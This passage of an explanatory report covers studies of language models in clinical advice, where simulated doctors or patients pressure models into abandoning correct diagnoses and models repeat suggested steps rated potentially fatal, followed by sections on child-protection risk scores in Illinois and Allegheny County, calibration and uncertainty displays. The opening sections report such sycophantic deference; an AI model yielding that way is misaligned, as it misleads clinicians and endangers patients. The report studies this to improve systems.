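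| Model | Wrong at first, accepted the right diagnosis | Right at first, accepted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with extra reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost everything, so its agreement was worthless as a second opinion. Dividing the first column by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a changed answer. The ratio is about 1 for GPT-4o, about 2 for GPT-5 without extra reasoning, and about 4 for GPT-5 with it, so a changed answer from the last of these is the strongest evidence that the doctor is right. But that version was more resistant to pressure in general and rejected most valid corrections too. A hospital that chose a model only for its resistance to pressure could end up with one that fails to use what its doctors know.

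The models responded differently when a simulated doctor gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 without extra reasoning accepted the diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the doctor gave reasons and 16.5% when the doctor merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). The researchers suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as a doctor's authoritative judgment.

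Doctors can mislead a model without arguing with it. When the simulated doctor shared a list of possible diagnoses that left out the right one, the models became more likely to leave it out too. The average increase was 5.4 percentage points, and the increase for GPT-4o was 29.8. When the doctor suggested next steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them.

Lopez and colleagues found some fairly simple remedies. One was to add a statement that the doctor was not confident in the reasoning. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered the right diagnoses lost to a misleading list without reducing the benefit of a good list. But an experienced doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to write that statement, so the software would have to add it. Another remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in most of the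 answers. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

### How much seniority should count

Other experiments have varied the objector's rank. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) put nine models through three rounds of pressure on 800 medical questions, counting only the questions each model had first answered correctly. By the third round, GPT-4o had abandoned 16.2% of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check again, and 96.2% when the user posed as the chief of medicine.

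Medical knowledge did not protect the models from pressure. GPT-4o was among the most accurate before the pressure began, but it was less steady than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were both accurate and fairly steady. Xiao and colleagues also trained models to keep their right answers almost every time. A model that never changes its answer would do well on their main score, so they separately tested whether models would accept valid corrections.

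A clinician's rank has a smaller effect when nobody applies repeated pressure. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 exam-style questions along with a clinician's answer, changing only the clinician's job title. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the Claude models in these tests, switched to a medical student's answer in 3.5% of disagreements and to a specialist's in 14.4%. Telling the model that the clinician had been right nine times out of nine had a similar effect, although the model could not check the claim.

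A valid reason mattered more than the adviser's rank. A medical student who gave one corrected 58.0% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, while a specialist who gave no reason corrected 36.4%. However, the models could not reliably recognize a bad reason. When Zhu and colleagues invented plausible arguments for wrong answers, the models abandoned about 30% of their correct answers.

Some deference to rank is reasonable. The researchers paired the same answers with every job title, so in their test a specialist was no more likely than a student to be right. In a hospital, the specialist usually is more likely to be right and may also have examined the patient, so a model that gave the two equal weight would discard useful evidence. A model goes wrong when it abandons a well-supported finding because someone senior repeats an objection without adding anything to it.

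The most extreme results come from GPT-4o, an old model, but newer models also yield to pressure. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models against patients who insisted on a mistaken diagnosis. After three rounds, the models adopted the patient's belief in 23.2% of cases, and in 32.1% when it resembled the right diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two best performers, adopted the similar diagnosis in only 15.7% of cases but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. Pressure can therefore make a model abandon a correct finding even when it does not accept the user's alternative. Patients also lack a senior doctor's authority, which the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports was the most effective kind of pressure in tests of models that read medical images.

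All these objectors were simulated, and nobody seems to have measured how often real senior doctors persuade a hospital's AI to abandon a correct finding. In a real exchange from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was right to change its answer because the doctor pointed to a fact that anyone could check. The AI had stated that a patient had a fever, and the doctor objected that the case description did not mention one. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold, and the AI corrected itself.

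The same distinction would help with the woman who fainted in the invented emergency room. If the doctor cites only 20 years of experience in replying that she is fine, the system should keep its estimate at 12% and ask what the doctor has noticed. If the doctor mentions the skipped meals, the system could reply, "The record did not include that, so the 12% estimate does not account for it. It may mean her risk is lower."

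## Illinois child-protection scores and the display of uncertainty

Few of the physicians in those experiments could see a confidence estimate for the AI's advice. Showing them a probability can mislead them if nobody has checked it. In Illinois, a program called Rapid Safety Feedback gave thousands of children a 90% or higher probability of being killed or seriously injured within two years. The figures were not real probabilities, and the state dropped the program in 2017.

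### How Illinois used the scores

The nonprofit Eckerd Connects built Rapid Safety Feedback in Florida to find patterns in the cases of children who had died or suffered severe abuse. In Illinois, Eckerd and a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, searched the files of the Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) and gave each child named in a hotline report a score from 1 to 100. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the results of a *Chicago Tribune* investigation, which found that the program had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90% or higher, and 369 of them, all under nine, a probability of 100%. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

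Yet some children who died had no high-risk score. One was Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old whom police found dead under a couch in April 2017. DCFS had investigated her family and household at least 10 times in the previous year. The Chronicle of Social Change names another, Itachi Boyle, who was also under two. In December 2017 the new DCFS director, Beverly Walker, said the program wasn't "predicting any of the bad cases" and ended the $366,000 contract (Associated Press, 2017). Her predecessor had awarded it without competitive bidding.

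The *Tribune* found many data-entry errors in the program's records for two of the children who died. The program also failed to link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or of other adults in the home. A caseworker who knew the household could therefore have known important facts that the score left out. Eckerd Connects blamed DCFS's data and said better data would have changed the results. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have published corrected scores that would test it.

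The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) found a different problem in "intact family" cases, in which children stay at home while the family receives help, usually after DCFS has confirmed abuse or neglect. DCFS gave many of these cases to private agencies, and between 20% and 30% came with a 90% "probability" of death or serious injury. The agencies' contracts did not let them decline cases. At some agencies, workers averaged 18 families each, although the limit was 10. A worker with 18 families would have had about four or five with this warning.

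DCFS gave the agencies no extra money or staff for these families, and after the first month it paid for only one visit a month. The inspector general, Denise Kane, argued that such ratings should have made someone ask whether the child was safe at home, even if the statistics were doubtful. That advice is reasonable for one alarming case but much harder to follow when a quarter of a worker's families have the same warning.

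Eckerd Connects replied that the 4,100 children made up less than 3% of more than 150,000 cases over two years. It had also recommended that high scores go to experienced staff trained in the model, rather than straight to front-line caseworkers. These points address the complaint about too many alerts, but they don't show whether the 90% figure was accurate.

### Checking the 90% figure

Calibration offers a way to check the figure. For every probability *p* that a calibrated model gives,

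Pr(harm within two years | stated probability = *p*) = *p*.

To check a group of children, add up their probabilities and compare the total with the number who came to harm. If 10 children have a 20% probability each, about two should come to harm. If 4,100 children have at least 90% each, the number should be at least

0.9 × 4,100 = 3,690.

Counting the 369 children at 100% separately raises the total to about 3,727. For the 100% predictions to be correct, all 369 would have to be killed or seriously injured.

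There seems to be no public count of harm among these 4,100 children, but statewide figures give a rough idea of how much was possible. The vendor scored children over two years, and each prediction covered the next two, so the harm could have happened at any time over about four years. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General counts deaths from any cause among children whose families had been involved with DCFS in the previous 12 months. Illinois DCFS's *Six-Year Statistics on Child Protective Services* (2023) gives the number of deaths reported as abuse or neglect, and Hodge (2018), in *Rauner officials release child abuse data*, gives the number that DCFS confirmed. Capitol Fax (2025) quotes a count of more than 3,000 serious injuries since July 2018 by the Illinois Answers Project, a news organization.

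| Type of harm | Cases per year | Approximate total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause, recent DCFS involvement | 96, 100 and 108 (fiscal years 2015–2017) | 400 |
| Reported abuse or neglect deaths | 244 and 283 (fiscal years 2018–2019) | 1,050 |
| Confirmed abuse or neglect deaths | about 75 | 300 |
| Serious injuries | about 450 (July 2018 to March 2025) | 1,800 |

Even if every reported death had been among the 4,100 children, more than 2,600 others in the group would have needed to suffer serious injuries for the 90% figure to be right. The statewide count of serious injuries was only about 1,800. In fact, many of the deaths and injuries must have happened to children outside the group, as the cases of Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle show.

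The comparison is much more reliable for deaths than for injuries. The injury count covers later years. The law behind it appears to require reports only for injuries to children in state care, so the count may leave out many children hurt at home. It is also unclear which injuries the vendor counted as serious.

It is unlikely that thousands of children were saved by prevention, because DCFS gave the intact families no additional help. Prevention could in principle explain some of the gap, since a correct warning can look wrong if someone acts on it in time.

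The vendor's explanation is the strongest evidence that the 90% figure was a similarity score displayed as a percentage. Eckerd Connects said the scores measured how closely a child's case matched past cases, and did not mean that death or serious injury would follow. It said it had corrected the "confusing" wording on the DCFS computer system. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the organization could have done better with the language.

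### A rank, a score and a probability

The program could still have been useful to a reviewer with limited time for choosing which files to review first. In an invented example, 1,500 of 150,000 children, or 1%, come to serious harm. A program flags 4,100 children, and 10% of them, or 410, come to harm. The flagged children face ten times the average risk, but the program misses the other 1,090 children who come to harm.

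A few terrible missed cases can't show that a program ranks children badly. To judge Rapid Safety Feedback, DCFS needed to know how many of the children the program flagged came to harm, how many of those it didn't flag did, and whether caseworkers would have chosen better on their own. Walker may well have been right to drop the program, but the public evidence does not include this information.

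A screen can present the same result in several ways. The wording below uses the invented program's figures.

| Kind of number | Meaning | Possible wording on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The child's place among other children | "This child's record is among the 3% most similar to past cases of death or serious injury." |
| Score | A point on a scale chosen by the designers | "Similarity to past cases: 94 on a scale from 1 to 100. This is not a percentage chance of harm." |
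| Probability | How often harm follows in similar cases | "Of every 100 children with scores in this range, about 10 were killed or seriously injured within two years." |

A rank is enough for a supervisor who has time to review 50 files and wants to know which to open. The rank doesn't show how much danger a child is in, because some child will always rank first, even in a year when none is harmed. A caseworker may also misread "top 3%" as a 97% chance of harm.

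A score also may not rise in proportion to risk. A child with a score of 90 isn't necessarily twice as likely to come to harm as a child with a score of 45. A caseworker deciding whether to remove a child from home needs a probability, because they must weigh the danger of staying against the harm of removal.

An agency can turn scores into probabilities by grouping children from past cases by score, calculating the percentage in each group who came to harm, and displaying that percentage instead of the score. In the invented example, a child with a score of 94 would get a probability of about 10%. The order of the children would stay roughly the same, but the caseworker would no longer think that harm was almost certain. The agency would need enough past cases, since a rate based on two or three injured children could easily be wrong.

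### Uncertainty about the child and about the model

Even when a 10% risk estimate is well calibrated, the caseworker can't be sure whether this child will come to harm. Ten of every 100 similar children will, and the caseworker can't tell from the record which ten. The frequency wording in the table makes this fairly clear.

The caseworker also needs to know whether 10% is the right figure for families in this place and this year. This uncertainty about the model is harder to show as a number. Rapid Safety Feedback originated in Florida, and in Illinois it used records with missing links between relatives. A margin of error on Semaj Crosby's score might have been narrow, because the software could not detect that the records were incomplete. The sentence "This score does not include investigations of other adults in the home" would have been more useful.

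Agencies can test for some of this uncertainty before they use a model. DCFS could have scored children from several years earlier, using only what was in their files at the time, then counted the deaths and injuries over the next two years. That would have shown that the 90% figure was false before any caseworker saw it. Reading the files of the children the program missed might also have revealed the unlinked records.

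Another test is to train the model again on slightly different data and see whose scores change. A child might get a 4 out of 10 from one version and a 7 from another, even though both versions are equally accurate overall. Someone who saw only one of those scores couldn't tell how much it depended on the choice of version.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested whether such differences affect real decisions. They worked with a highly selective American university that was reviewing 19,545 applications in 2022. Many applicants no longer sent standardized test scores, so the university used a model to help admissions officers decide which applications should get early or extra attention.

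The researchers built two models that predicted whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used grades, courses, essays, activities and personal background, but not recommendation letters or the main test scores. One model learned from the previous year's applications and the other from the previous two years'. They were about equally accurate. On one set of past applications, they scored 0.869 and 0.878 on AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia models.

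Officers saw a score from 1 to 10, with 10 given to the tenth of the pool most likely to get in. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. The scores differed most for applicants in the middle of the range. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

The researchers then measured the effect of the higher score among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed:

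Pr(admitted | officers saw the higher score) − Pr(admitted | officers saw the lower score).

The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model also showed no clear effect. The effect did not consistently grow with the gap between the two scores. Showing the higher score seemed to help applicants in one group with a four-point gap but hurt those in another with a five-point gap.

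Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little influence on admissions. Their data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But so few of these applicants were admitted that even one point would matter, because it would raise an applicant's chance from 4% to 5%. The result is good evidence that officers did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the score made no difference.

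Applicants with higher scores got in much more often. That doesn't show that the scores influenced officers, because the models had learned to predict officers' decisions from much of the same information. The officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them but disregarded small differences. The experiment can't show which. It also can't show whether the officers were right to resist the scores, since there is no agreed correct list of students to admit.

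The setting probably made it easier for the officers to resist the score. They were experienced and read each application in full, and the university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cutoff. Lee and colleagues cite a randomized trial with a similar result, in which giving judges a risk score at bail hearings had little overall effect on their decisions. An overloaded caseworker who sees "90% probability of death or serious injury" would probably find the score much harder to resist.

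The experiment showed how much uncertainty a single score can leave out. It didn't test whether practitioners benefit from seeing that uncertainty, because the officers saw only one of the two scores for each applicant.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a system's estimate of the chance that its advice is right. Ideally, practitioners would accept advice with high confidence and look more closely at the rest. To find out whether a display helps them do this, researchers can compare two acceptance rates:

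discrimination = Pr(accept | advice is right) − Pr(accept | advice is wrong).

Getting people to reject more wrong advice doesn't show that a display works, because they may be rejecting right advice just as often. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and a vague warning lowers acceptance from 80% to 60% for right and wrong advice alike. Practitioners then accept 2 fewer wrong recommendations and 18 fewer right ones, and their discrimination between right and wrong advice is zero both before and after the warning.

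*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews several earlier studies of such displays. In one, confidence scores made people more likely to accept the recommendations with higher scores but did not improve their decisions. The cases with low scores were also hard for people, so they had nothing better to rely on. Confidence scores should help more when practitioners have information about those cases that the AI lacks, as a caseworker who has met the family may.

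Another study in the review found that people's experience of an AI's accuracy affected their acceptance more than its stated confidence did. This is a reason for an agency to show the system's record next to its confidence: "Last year, this system gave 200 families a probability near 10%. Serious harm followed in 19 of them."

The format in which uncertainty is shown may also matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on skin cancer screening. When the AI's uncertainty was shown as a frequency, such as "10 out of 100," people adjusted their reliance more appropriately and were less likely to favor advice that confirmed their own view. Age and familiarity with statistics also affected how well people performed with the AI, so an agency should test the wording on its own staff.

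### Ranges and prediction sets

A range is a common way to show uncertainty about a quantity. For example, a hospital might forecast that a ward will need between six and nine nurses on Friday night. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value 95% of the time.

Rollwagen and colleagues tested such ranges with 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. Each participant tried three versions of a program that forecast patients' care needs and staff absences: one without ranges, one with them, and one that added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened. The ranges were shaded bands around the forecast line, with a short explanation that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

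Many participants misread the ranges. When asked on which days the forecast of care needs was most certain, they identified 41% of the right days on average. They did much better at finding the days when the ward's schedule needed changing, scoring about 94% with or without the ranges. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale when the ranges were shown, and their answers did not improve.

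Lower confidence had no clear connection with how well participants did, though it could be healthy if they had been too sure of themselves. Showing past forecasts seemed to help them identify the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, as they found 75% of those days instead of 44%. But that version always came last, so practice may explain some of the gain. Participants also did slightly worse with it on the question about care needs. With only 16 people, the study is better evidence that professionals can misunderstand ranges than of which version works best.

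A prediction set is a list of possible answers instead of a range of numbers. A diagnostic system might list pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. Its lists would be built so that 90% of them include the right diagnosis. Patients with clear signs would get a short list and those with confusing signs a longer one, so the doctor could judge from the length how uncertain the prediction was.

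The 90% is usually an average over all patients, which can hide poor results for the hardest cases. Suppose the list includes the right diagnosis for 855 of 900 ordinary patients but only 45 of 100 unusual ones. Its overall rate is still 90%, but it misses the diagnosis for more than half of the unusual patients, who may be the ones the doctor most wants help with.

Prediction sets are also poorly suited to rare harms. If 1% of children come to serious harm, a system could assign every child a set containing only "no serious harm" and be right 99% of the time. It would satisfy even a 99% guarantee without identifying any child in danger.

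It is also uncertain how practitioners would use such a list. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians who saw several treatment options often picked one from the list, whether or not the list was good. Those lists, however, had no such guarantee.

### Hedges

A language model can also express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure." In a new experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, 210 people judged an AI's moves in a puzzle. A person had told the AI which piece to place, and the participants had to decide whether the AI had chosen correctly. Most of them could not see the piece. The participants were not professionals judging work in their own field, but the experiment separates good hedges from bad ones unusually clearly.

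The AI's ordinary messages often just repeated the instruction. Participants who saw them accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not distinguish them from right ones. Another group saw a precise description of the chosen piece, plus a hedge whenever the AI was wrong. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

That is close to the best result hedging could achieve, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and put the hedges there, whereas a real system has to guess. When they placed the hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty instead, participants followed the hedges but did not make better decisions. The AI's uncertainty was only slightly higher for wrong moves than for right ones, so many hedges were in the wrong places.

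An earlier study that Poelitz and colleagues describe found a similar problem with answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure." People accepted fewer of the AI's answers, but their own answers did not become more accurate. A hospital that adds "this may be wrong" to every AI recommendation should expect no better. Practitioners may trust the system less or learn to ignore the warning, but it doesn't show them which recommendations are wrong.

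Showing that an AI's separate conclusions match can instead make people too trusting. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that used photographs and written specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source. When the two conclusions matched, these participants accepted the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing conflicting conclusions did not change their decisions.

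The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two conclusions agreed, so participants could not use agreement to judge accuracy. In real systems they often can, so accepting more advice when the sources agree might be sensible, but an agency would have to check this first. If two versions of a child-protection model both rely on the same incomplete file, their agreement is weak evidence that the child is safe.

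The lack of response to disagreement also weakens the case for showing practitioners two models' scores. "One version gives this child a 4 and another gives a 7" may not help a caseworker who doesn't know what to do about it. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. The caseworker could be told, "The two versions differ because one counts older reports about this family. Check whether those reports are still relevant." Nobody seems to have tested such a message with caseworkers.

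### When a calibrated number is still misleading

These displays all show the chance that a prediction is wrong about the recorded outcome, but they can't show that the record itself is misleading. A probability can be perfectly calibrated and still reflect a data artifact, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

In an invented example, an agency has two groups of 10,000 children, and 4% of each group suffer a serious injury. Families in one group use public clinics whose staff report most injuries, so the agency records three-quarters of them. Families in the other group see private doctors who report fewer, so the agency records one-quarter.

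| Group | Actual injuries | Recorded injuries | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public clinics | 400 | 300 | 3% |
| Private doctors | 400 | 100 | 1% |

A model trained on these records gives the first group a probability of 3% and the second 1%. Both figures match the records, so the model passes a calibration test in each group. Yet it rates children who use public clinics as three times as likely to be injured, although the real risk is the same. A caseworker who objects that the other families face the same danger would be right.

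As with the untested heart patients, more data of the same kind would only make the wrong figures more precise. Stating the risk as a frequency would not help either, because "3 out of 100 children" would still refer only to injuries the agency had recorded.

The admissions models have a similar limit. They predict whom the university would have admitted in the past, so if officers used to overlook good applicants from small rural schools, a calibrated score would repeat that mistake. Both models would probably do this, and their agreement would make the low scores look more reliable.

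A screen should therefore name the recorded outcome as well as the probability: "About 3 in 100 similar children later had a serious injury that this agency recorded." The agency could then compare its predictions with information that doesn't depend on who reports to it, such as death certificates. Deaths are rare, so this would take many years of records or several agencies working together. Until then, a caseworker who sees the 3% and the 1% can't tell how much of the difference is due to who reported the injuries rather than how many children were injured.

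## Child-abuse hotline screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, also gives child-protection staff a risk score, but much more is known about its effects than about those of the Illinois program. Researchers whom the county allowed to study its records have examined what staff did when they disagreed with the score, including during a period when a technical fault made many scores wrong.

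### How the tool works

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, the county can choose whether to investigate. A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and recommends sending an investigator or closing the report. A supervisor then reviews the recommendation. Since August 2016, screeners have also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before making a recommendation.

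The tool uses county records about everyone in the household, including earlier reports to child protection, court and jail records, and birth records (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026). It does not use race. For each child, it estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It then converts the estimates into scores from 1 to 20, each covering about 5% of children, and shows the screener only the highest score in the household. The scores are ranks, unlike the false probabilities that alarmed caseworkers in Illinois. A 20 means that at least one child in the household is in the highest-risk group.

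A 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that developers built the first version of the screening tool from nearly 77,000 reports and about 800 pieces of information. Screeners could already look up such records, but they had no time to read them all and little guidance on how to use them. They had been investigating almost half of the reports that the tool scored as lowest-risk and closing a quarter of those it scored as highest-risk.

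The county attaches a default to some scores, meaning a choice that takes effect unless someone changes it. These are the rules the county described in 2024:

| Highest score and children's ages | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | A "high-risk protocol" notice with no number | Investigate, unless a supervisor approves closing the report |
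| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older | A "low-risk protocol" notice with no number | Close the report, though staff may investigate without special approval |
| Anything else | The score | None |

The county added the low-risk default in late 2018. At first it covered only scores below 10 in families whose children were all at least 12, but the county later widened it.

Supervisors regularly override the defaults, and in the tool's early days they overrode about a quarter of the high-risk ones. But a default can change what people do even when they doubt the score. In interviews described in the county's review, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence what they conclude about a family.

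### Removal from home as a measure of danger

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years." The department's older page, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), describes it more exactly as the likelihood of a foster care placement. Placement is a proxy outcome, a recorded event used in place of the outcome that matters, serious harm to a child.

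The agency's own decisions help produce this proxy. Among investigated children with the same record *X*,

Pr(removed | *X*) = Pr(in danger | *X*) × Pr(removed | in danger, *X*) + Pr(safe | *X*) × Pr(removed | safe, *X*).

Only the first factor on the right measures danger to the child. The two probabilities of removal depend on what investigators notice, what judges accept, and whether a relative can take the child in without a court order.

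In an invented example, the county investigates 1,000 children in each of two towns, and 50 in each are in serious danger. In the first town, courts remove 40 of those 50, along with 20 who are safe. In the second, relatives often step in, so courts remove only 25 of the 50, along with 5 who are safe. A model trained on these records to predict removal gives children in the first town a 6% risk and those in the second 3%, although the danger is the same.

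If screeners follow the model, the county will investigate more families in the first town. The tool counts past contact with child protection, so those families may score higher the next time someone calls. This can entrench past practice without anyone intending it. The proxy can also hide danger. If a social worker visits a struggling family every week and the child stays safely at home, the record shows no removal, so the family can look low-risk, much as intensive care made asthma look harmless.

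Removal has some advantages over the other available outcomes, because a judge has to order it and the law reserves it for serious and unresolved dangers. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped that outcome because people may call about things other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is probably a better guide to harm than another report, but a screener who reads "harm" on a web page can't tell how much the score depends on the agency's past decisions.

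The best check is an outcome that child-protection staff do not decide, such as hospital treatment for injuries. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a randomized trial in Colorado by Grimon and Mills, in which giving screeners a similar score reduced the number of children hospitalized with injuries. This is strong evidence that such scores can protect children, although the trial tested a different tool in a county with few Black families.

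A second trial is harder to interpret. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 reports in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, the highest-risk children were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The drop may mean that children were safer, but some of it could be because more of them no longer lived at home.

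### When a fault showed screeners the wrong scores

Until February 2019, a fault in the Allegheny tool made some of its database searches return zero instead of the true figure. The tool might have counted a family with six earlier reports as having none. Screeners did not know about the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment to test whether people follow wrong advice, comparing the scores that staff had seen in 2016 and 2017 with corrected scores.

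At that time, a removal score of 18 or more produced a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report. In a 2022 reanalysis under the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted how often the flag was wrong.

| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

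The fault hid more than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared. But most of the affected families still had fairly high scores on the screen, and only about 10% of cases had scores that were off by more than five points.

In the 2020 analysis, staff investigated 57% of the reports with a mistaken flag, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. There were so few mistaken flags that chance could easily explain the difference. Fogliato and colleagues also found a hint of automation bias. Staff seemed more likely to investigate a family with a mistaken flag than a similar family without one, and those investigations led to services less often. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard.

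The evidence on missing flags is much stronger. When the correct score warranted a flag, staff investigated at about the same rate whether or not they saw one, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Similarly, among reports with a middling displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services, compared with 15% in the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

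Staff could do this because they still had the call and the county's database, which held the correct records, and they looked at those records before running the tool. They may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. The correct score summarizes the same files they were reading, so their decisions would have tracked it even if they had ignored the number on the screen.

Screeners' decisions changed after the tool arrived, so they did not ignore it altogether. Among reports whose correct score called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 65% to 77%, while among the rest it fell from 61% to 49%. Most of the flags never appeared, so the default cannot explain the whole increase. The displayed scores, though too low, may have been high enough to cause concern, or the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general.

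The size of these effects is uncertain because the fault did not affect families at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a family's characteristics whether its score would be wrong. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have been in more danger than other families whose correct scores were the same, and screeners would then have had other reasons to investigate them.

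The tool showed none of the figures behind its score. If the screen had included "Earlier reports: 0" for a family with six, a screener might have spotted the fault in the first week. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners might instead have trusted the summary and stopped opening the file. Counting overrides could have helped without that risk. If investigators keep finding serious problems in families with low scores, the agency has reason to check the software, even if no single screener sees enough cases to suspect a fault.

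### Senior and newer screeners

Many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, so they had practice reading the records for themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had always had a score would do as well. To examine this, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, used 28,736 reports to compare 11 senior screeners who had worked before and after the tool's introduction, 16 newer ones who had started after it, and 49 temporary staff.

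The study found no evidence that senior screeners were better at compensating for wrong scores. This is mildly reassuring about the newer staff, but each group had so few screeners that the study could have missed a real difference.

Senior screeners were more likely than newer ones to recommend an investigation at almost every score, even after the researchers accounted for the allegations and the family's characteristics. Newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complicated cases to experienced staff, which might explain part of the gap.

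Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of which children were in danger, so they could not tell which group made better decisions. The senior screeners may have noticed dangers that the tool missed, or they may have sent investigators to too many families. An agency that treats agreement with the score as a sign of good work would favor the newer staff without knowing whether their decisions were better. It may also lose the senior screeners' knowledge as they leave, a particular concern in a job with high turnover.

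### Racial gaps and consistency

About half of the county's neglect reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black. Before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated reports involving Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than reports involving White children. Among reports with the same score and similar details, the gap was 6.4 points.

Two main studies measured what happened to such gaps afterward. One, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, used reports from 2010 to 2019. The county commissioned the other, a Stanford evaluation, and summarized it in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

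| Gap between Black and White children | Rittenhouse and colleagues | Stanford evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 31% smaller (48% at the same score) | 32% smaller |
| Cases opened for services | – | 92% smaller |
| Removals from home | 48% smaller within three months | 100% smaller within six months |

The Stanford results for investigations and removals were not statistically significant, so they do not establish that the removal gap disappeared. Much of the evaluation's later period also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The removal estimate from Rittenhouse and colleagues is of borderline significance. Their result for investigations is firmer, but the overall gap seems to have grown again in later years. The improvement lasted among the highest-risk reports, where the default applies.

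Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the gap. They looked only at the first 17 months after the tool was introduced and used a different method. Two of the three researchers on the more favorable study, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also helped build the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose.

An agency could narrow the gap by investigating more White families for no good reason, so Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for two kinds of mistakes. The first was closing a report on a child whom a court removed from home within six months. Such mistakes fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving White children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. The second was investigating a family when no removal followed. This became slightly less common overall but more common among the highest-risk families. Both measures rely on removals, so they cannot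 reveal bias in the removals themselves.

Decisions also became more consistent across screeners, so a family's chance of being investigated probably depended less on who took the call. Among 29 screeners who worked in both periods, several had very large racial gaps in their decisions before the tool was introduced, and gaps that large were less common afterward.

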